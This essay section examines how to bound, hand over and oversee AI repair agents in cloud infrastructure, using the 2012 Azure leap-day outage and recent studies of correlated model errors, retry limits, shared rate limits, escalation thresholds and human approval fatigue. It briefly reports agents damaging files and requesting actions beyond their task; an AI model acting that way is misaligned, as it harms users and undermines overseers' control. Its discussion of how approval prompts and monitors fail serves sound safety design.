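Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. This agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models,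 even those from different companies. Some of it could come from mistakes in the answer key, since models that gave the same correct answer would then be marked wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. If *n* forecasters make errors of equal size with a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging their forecasts leaves this share of the error variance:

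ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*

For three models with a correlation of 0.77, the share of variance that remains is 0.85, so the second and third models remove only 15 per cent. Adding more models could never bring that share below 0.77. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would remove 53 per cent.

Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14 per cent of questions. For repair agents, this suggests testing a dissenting diagnosis when the test is easy to run, since a vote would discard it.

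These studies cover exam questions and forecasts, and repair could differ. Agents on different servers usually read different data, which should make their errors less alike, but on leap day the data would have been the same everywhere. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one is wrong. One could apply this measure to repair agents, but no published figure seems to exist for them.

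### A bound on retries

Azure's limit of three attempts gave transient faults a chance to clear without letting the host agent restart a VM forever. On leap day, the second and third attempts only added 50 minutes of delay. The count started over whenever the fabric controller recreated the VM on another server.

Podala Narasimha proposes a limit that follows the object under repair. A "circuit breaker" stops the agent and calls a person after several failed repairs of the same object, or when a change does not improve the signal that raised the alarm. A separate limit restricts how many changes the agent may make in a given time. The paper describes an agent that keeps restarting an application when the problem is in a database. It reports no measurements and does not specify how many attempts to allow. In Azure, the circuit breaker would have worked across servers only if a VM's history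 had moved with it.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which a checking program blocks dangerous actions. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This limit counts blocked actions, not failed repairs, so an agent whose permitted repairs keep failing would never reach it. Google's repair agent, AI Operator, waits for a set period after a repair and investigates again if the alert persists. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, gives no maximum number of rounds.

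The leap-day case suggests a better use for the second attempt. After the first timeout at 4:25 PM, the agent could have requested an empty trial VM on a server known to be healthy. That VM would have timed out too by 4:50 PM, making a hardware fault on the first server very unlikely 25 minutes before the first servers entered the Human Investigate state at 5:15 PM. The trial should not count against the healthy server, because the test would then spread the fault.

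### The diagnosis that comes with a handover

When the attempts ran out in 2012, the host agent reported a faulty server. Such a report helps when a disk has failed, because the technician knows which machine to examine. On leap day it sent people to examine servers that weren't faulty, and it did not distinguish what the host agent had observed from what it had concluded.

AI Operator gives people more information. If it cannot find the cause or the situation is outside its safe limits, it calls an engineer and posts its full investigation history on the incident page. *AI in SRE*, an article by Malesevic and Heiser about the same programme, adds that an agent must be able to explain which options it considered and rejected.

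There is some evidence that AI diagnosis helps engineers. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that, in a controlled comparison, engineers who received an AI-generated hypothesis ended the harm from incidents 10 per cent faster. The figure is Google's own, and because it is an average, it does not show how much time engineers lose when the hypothesis is wrong.

More text is not always more useful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the agent had asked for approval, but the request showed a command without its effects, so the user could not judge it. A person who takes over a repair needs to know what has happened, and for the leap-day fault four lines would have been enough:

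- The guest agent has not made contact after three starts, each with a wait of 25 minutes.
- The other VMs on this server are still sending heartbeats.
- Nobody has checked the guest agent's log or looked for the same symptom on other servers.
- The cause could be this server's hardware or software that would fail on any server.

If every agent reported in this form, ordinary software could also compare the first lines and find that many servers had the same symptom.

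### What continues after a handover

The Human Investigate state was only a partial handover to people, because service healing still moved all the server's VMs. Moving them helps customers when a server is dead, but on leap day it shut down working VMs and spread the fault to other servers.

The fabric controller could have moved only the VM that had failed and left the others running. In the earlier example with invented numbers, moving one VM instead of four from each failed server would have kept every wave at five failures, and 15 servers instead of 105 would have failed after 225 minutes. But the cluster would have taken twelve and a half hours to reach its threshold of 50 failed servers, so slowing the spread makes an earlier alarm more important.

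In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that can choose to carry out a repair, call a person, wait for more evidence or do nothing. Such an agent could hand over a VM and deliberately leave the rest of the server alone.

A handover also has to cover other agents that may be working on the same problem. Google's "Red Button" lets engineers pause all agents' actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the permission to act without approval throughout its systems. Pausing everything at once can stop a repair halfway and leave a server between two versions, a danger the white paper does not discuss. In 2012, people spent most of a day restoring servers after repeated version changes. An agent should probably finish or undo its current step before it stops, unless that step is causing the damage.

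### A count that all agents share

The cluster threshold stopped the spread without anyone knowing the cause. Its weaknesses were that each cluster counted its failed servers separately and included a server only after it had been failing for 75 minutes.

A separate limit for each AI agent would be weaker still. If 1,000 agents may each move three VMs, they may move 3,000 in total. Google therefore sends its agents' changes through a central program that checks for spare capacity and conflicting actions and applies a global rate limit. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) likewise proposes raising an alarm when agents exceed certain thresholds and keeping the usual human controls as a fallback.

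The shared count does not need AI. Malesevic and Heiser advise against replacing conventional automation that already works, and a simple counter allows no exceptions, whatever reasons an agent gives.

For a fault like the leap-day error, counting moves would be better than counting failures. In the invented example, the controller had moved 20 VMs by 6:30 PM and was about to move 80 more. A limit of 50 moves would have stopped it after 30 of those 80. In total, 55 servers would have failed instead of 105, and the alarm would have come 75 minutes earlier. The count should include moves ordered by people and by other companies' agents, because a VM that cannot start will cause the same trouble whoever moved it.

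### Rules for the people who take over

In the 2012 outage, the cluster threshold handed control to people, who found the date error 83 minutes after the first clusters reached the threshold. No repair rule could have found that error. But in the early morning, the same people disconnected every VM in seven clusters, so the outage does not show that all would have been well if the software had called for help sooner.

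The automatic safeguards constrained only the fabric controller. Engineers also normally rolled out updates in stages, but they could skip the stages, and they did. Mark Russinovich's conclusion that software should enforce such steps applies here, and Google follows the same principle with its agents. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google's tools must be unable to take down production by themselves, "regardless of who or what is calling them". The central program applies the same safety checks to requests from people and agents.

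Such a program might have refused to change seven clusters at once. It would also need to permit the second blast update, when the clusters had no working connections left. A limit on how many working VMs a change may touch at once would have blocked the first update and allowed the second. The limit would have to define "working" by network traffic, not heartbeats.

Agents could also check repairs made by people. Software can easily compare the version of a networking plugin with the version of the host agent in the same package, which is tedious for a tired engineer. An agent that only reads the package and raises objections would add little risk.

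### Where to set the limit

A shared limit has the same drawback as the cluster threshold. A low limit can stop needed healing when a rack loses power, while a high one lets a software fault do more damage before healing stops.

These invented values show the trade-off for one cluster. Each server holds ten VMs. Every year, 20 hardware incidents take out eight servers each, and two take out 40 each. A spreading software fault occurs once every two years. If a hardware incident reaches the limit, all its VMs stay down for an hour, until a person allows healing to resume. A software fault stops exactly at the limit, and its VMs stay down for five hours.

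| Limit, in failed servers | Needless calls a year | VM-hours lost to needless stops | VM-hours lost to software faults | Total | Total if people respond in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 2,400 | 125 | 2,525 | 725 |
| 20 | 2 | 800 | 500 | 1,300 | 700 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

If people take an hour to respond, limits of 20 and 50 are about equally good. If they respond in 15 minutes, 5 and 20 are both much better than 50. A lower limit is also better when software faults are more frequent. With two faults a year instead of one every two years, and a response time of an hour, the totals for limits of 20 and 50 become 2,800 and 5,000. A company whose agents all run on one model may have more shared faults than it is used to, so it has a reason to start with a low limit.

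The table makes the higher limits look better than they are, because on leap day many more servers could fail after the count had reached the limit. A company can also shorten needless stops. If all the failed servers are in one rack, a power failure is likely, and the software could start one trial VM elsewhere and resume healing if that VM works. Kubernetes makes a similar exception when a whole zone fails.

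#### A measured trade-off

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, measured a related trade-off with GuardedAct, a system that decides which of a language model's repairs need a person's approval. It first simulates each repair on a simplified copy of the service and estimates the harm to other components, *B*. It then calculates a score:

score = 1 − (*B* ÷ *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

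*B*max is the largest estimated harm among the proposed repairs, and *r* rates how easily this type of action can be undone, from 0 to 1. The researchers set *r* at 0.10 for a restart and 0.90 for restoring an old setting. If the estimated harm of each is half of *B*max, the restart scores 0.55 and restoring the setting scores 0.95. With a threshold of 0.6, only the restart needs approval.

| Threshold | Repairs that do harm | Recovery within five minutes | Repairs sent to a person |
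|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 94% | 5% |
| 0.55 | Below 4% | 90% | 28% |
| 0.70 | Below 4% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.9 | Below 2% | 65% | 80% |

At the top of the scale, extra caution reduced harm by two percentage points but lowered recovery by 17 points. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from one test application with five types of fault and are hard to reconcile. A low threshold of 0.3 gave the best recovery rate, yet removing the threshold altogether reportedly lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points.

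GuardedAct would probably not have detected the leap-day fault. Its simulation replays recent measurements and does not run the real start-up code, so moving one VM would have looked harmless.

Dai and colleagues found that sending more decisions to people does not necessarily make repair safer. Their system escalated 36.5 per cent of its decisions, and 11.2 per cent of its decisions led to a failed or harmful repair. A version with a fixed threshold escalated more, 43.8 per cent, but had a slightly higher rate of failed or harmful repairs, 12.4 per cent. The rate for a language model without such a check was 21.4 per cent. The operators in the training data were simulated, and each test had a fault in only one service.

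The system also acts alone more readily when the staff on duty are busy. This makes sense for unrelated faults, but in a common-cause failure the staff are busy because many things have failed together, so the system would act alone more readily at the worst time. A count across servers should override this adjustment.

### Objections to relying on people

Human review is slow, and a customer's VM stays down while an agent waits for an answer. The cluster threshold avoided part of this delay because automatic repair stopped before people were called in, and ordinary failures never needed a person's approval. An agent could work the same way, repairing single faults on its own and stopping only when the shared count is unusually high.

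This weakens protection against a single bad repair. Google Cloud gives the usual argument for approving each repair, that a command can be safe in one state of the system and unsafe in another. A person who knows about a current outage elsewhere may see a danger the agent has missed.

But people who approve many actions soon stop reading them. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its requests, according to Anthropic. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of them rejected it, whereas the automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers who had already seen at least 50 requests rejected the dangerous command about 5 per cent of the time. Anthropic sells the automatic check, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects.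 The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Other studies find the same tendency, though not always as strongly. In the randomised experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve actions one by one accepted 40.3 per cent of requests that went beyond the agent's task. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when short of time.

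These results are a reason to ask people less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. Users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read the plans. Autopilot's designers did not want developers to rely on alerts about single computers, but they still allowed alerts about patterns across many.

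Fewer approval requests would not have been enough in 2012, however. Azure's engineers had one important package to judge, not a whole night of approvals, and they trusted a test that left out the network.

People also lose practice as agents take over routine repairs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially and want engineers to design safeguards instead. But AI Operator hands over the incidents it cannot solve, which are likely to be the hardest. Malesevic and Heiser require a manual or automatic backup for every agent, and a manual backup works only if somebody still knows how to use it. Regular drills, like those in which Cloudflare's employees practised emergency access, would preserve some of this skill but would take engineers' time.
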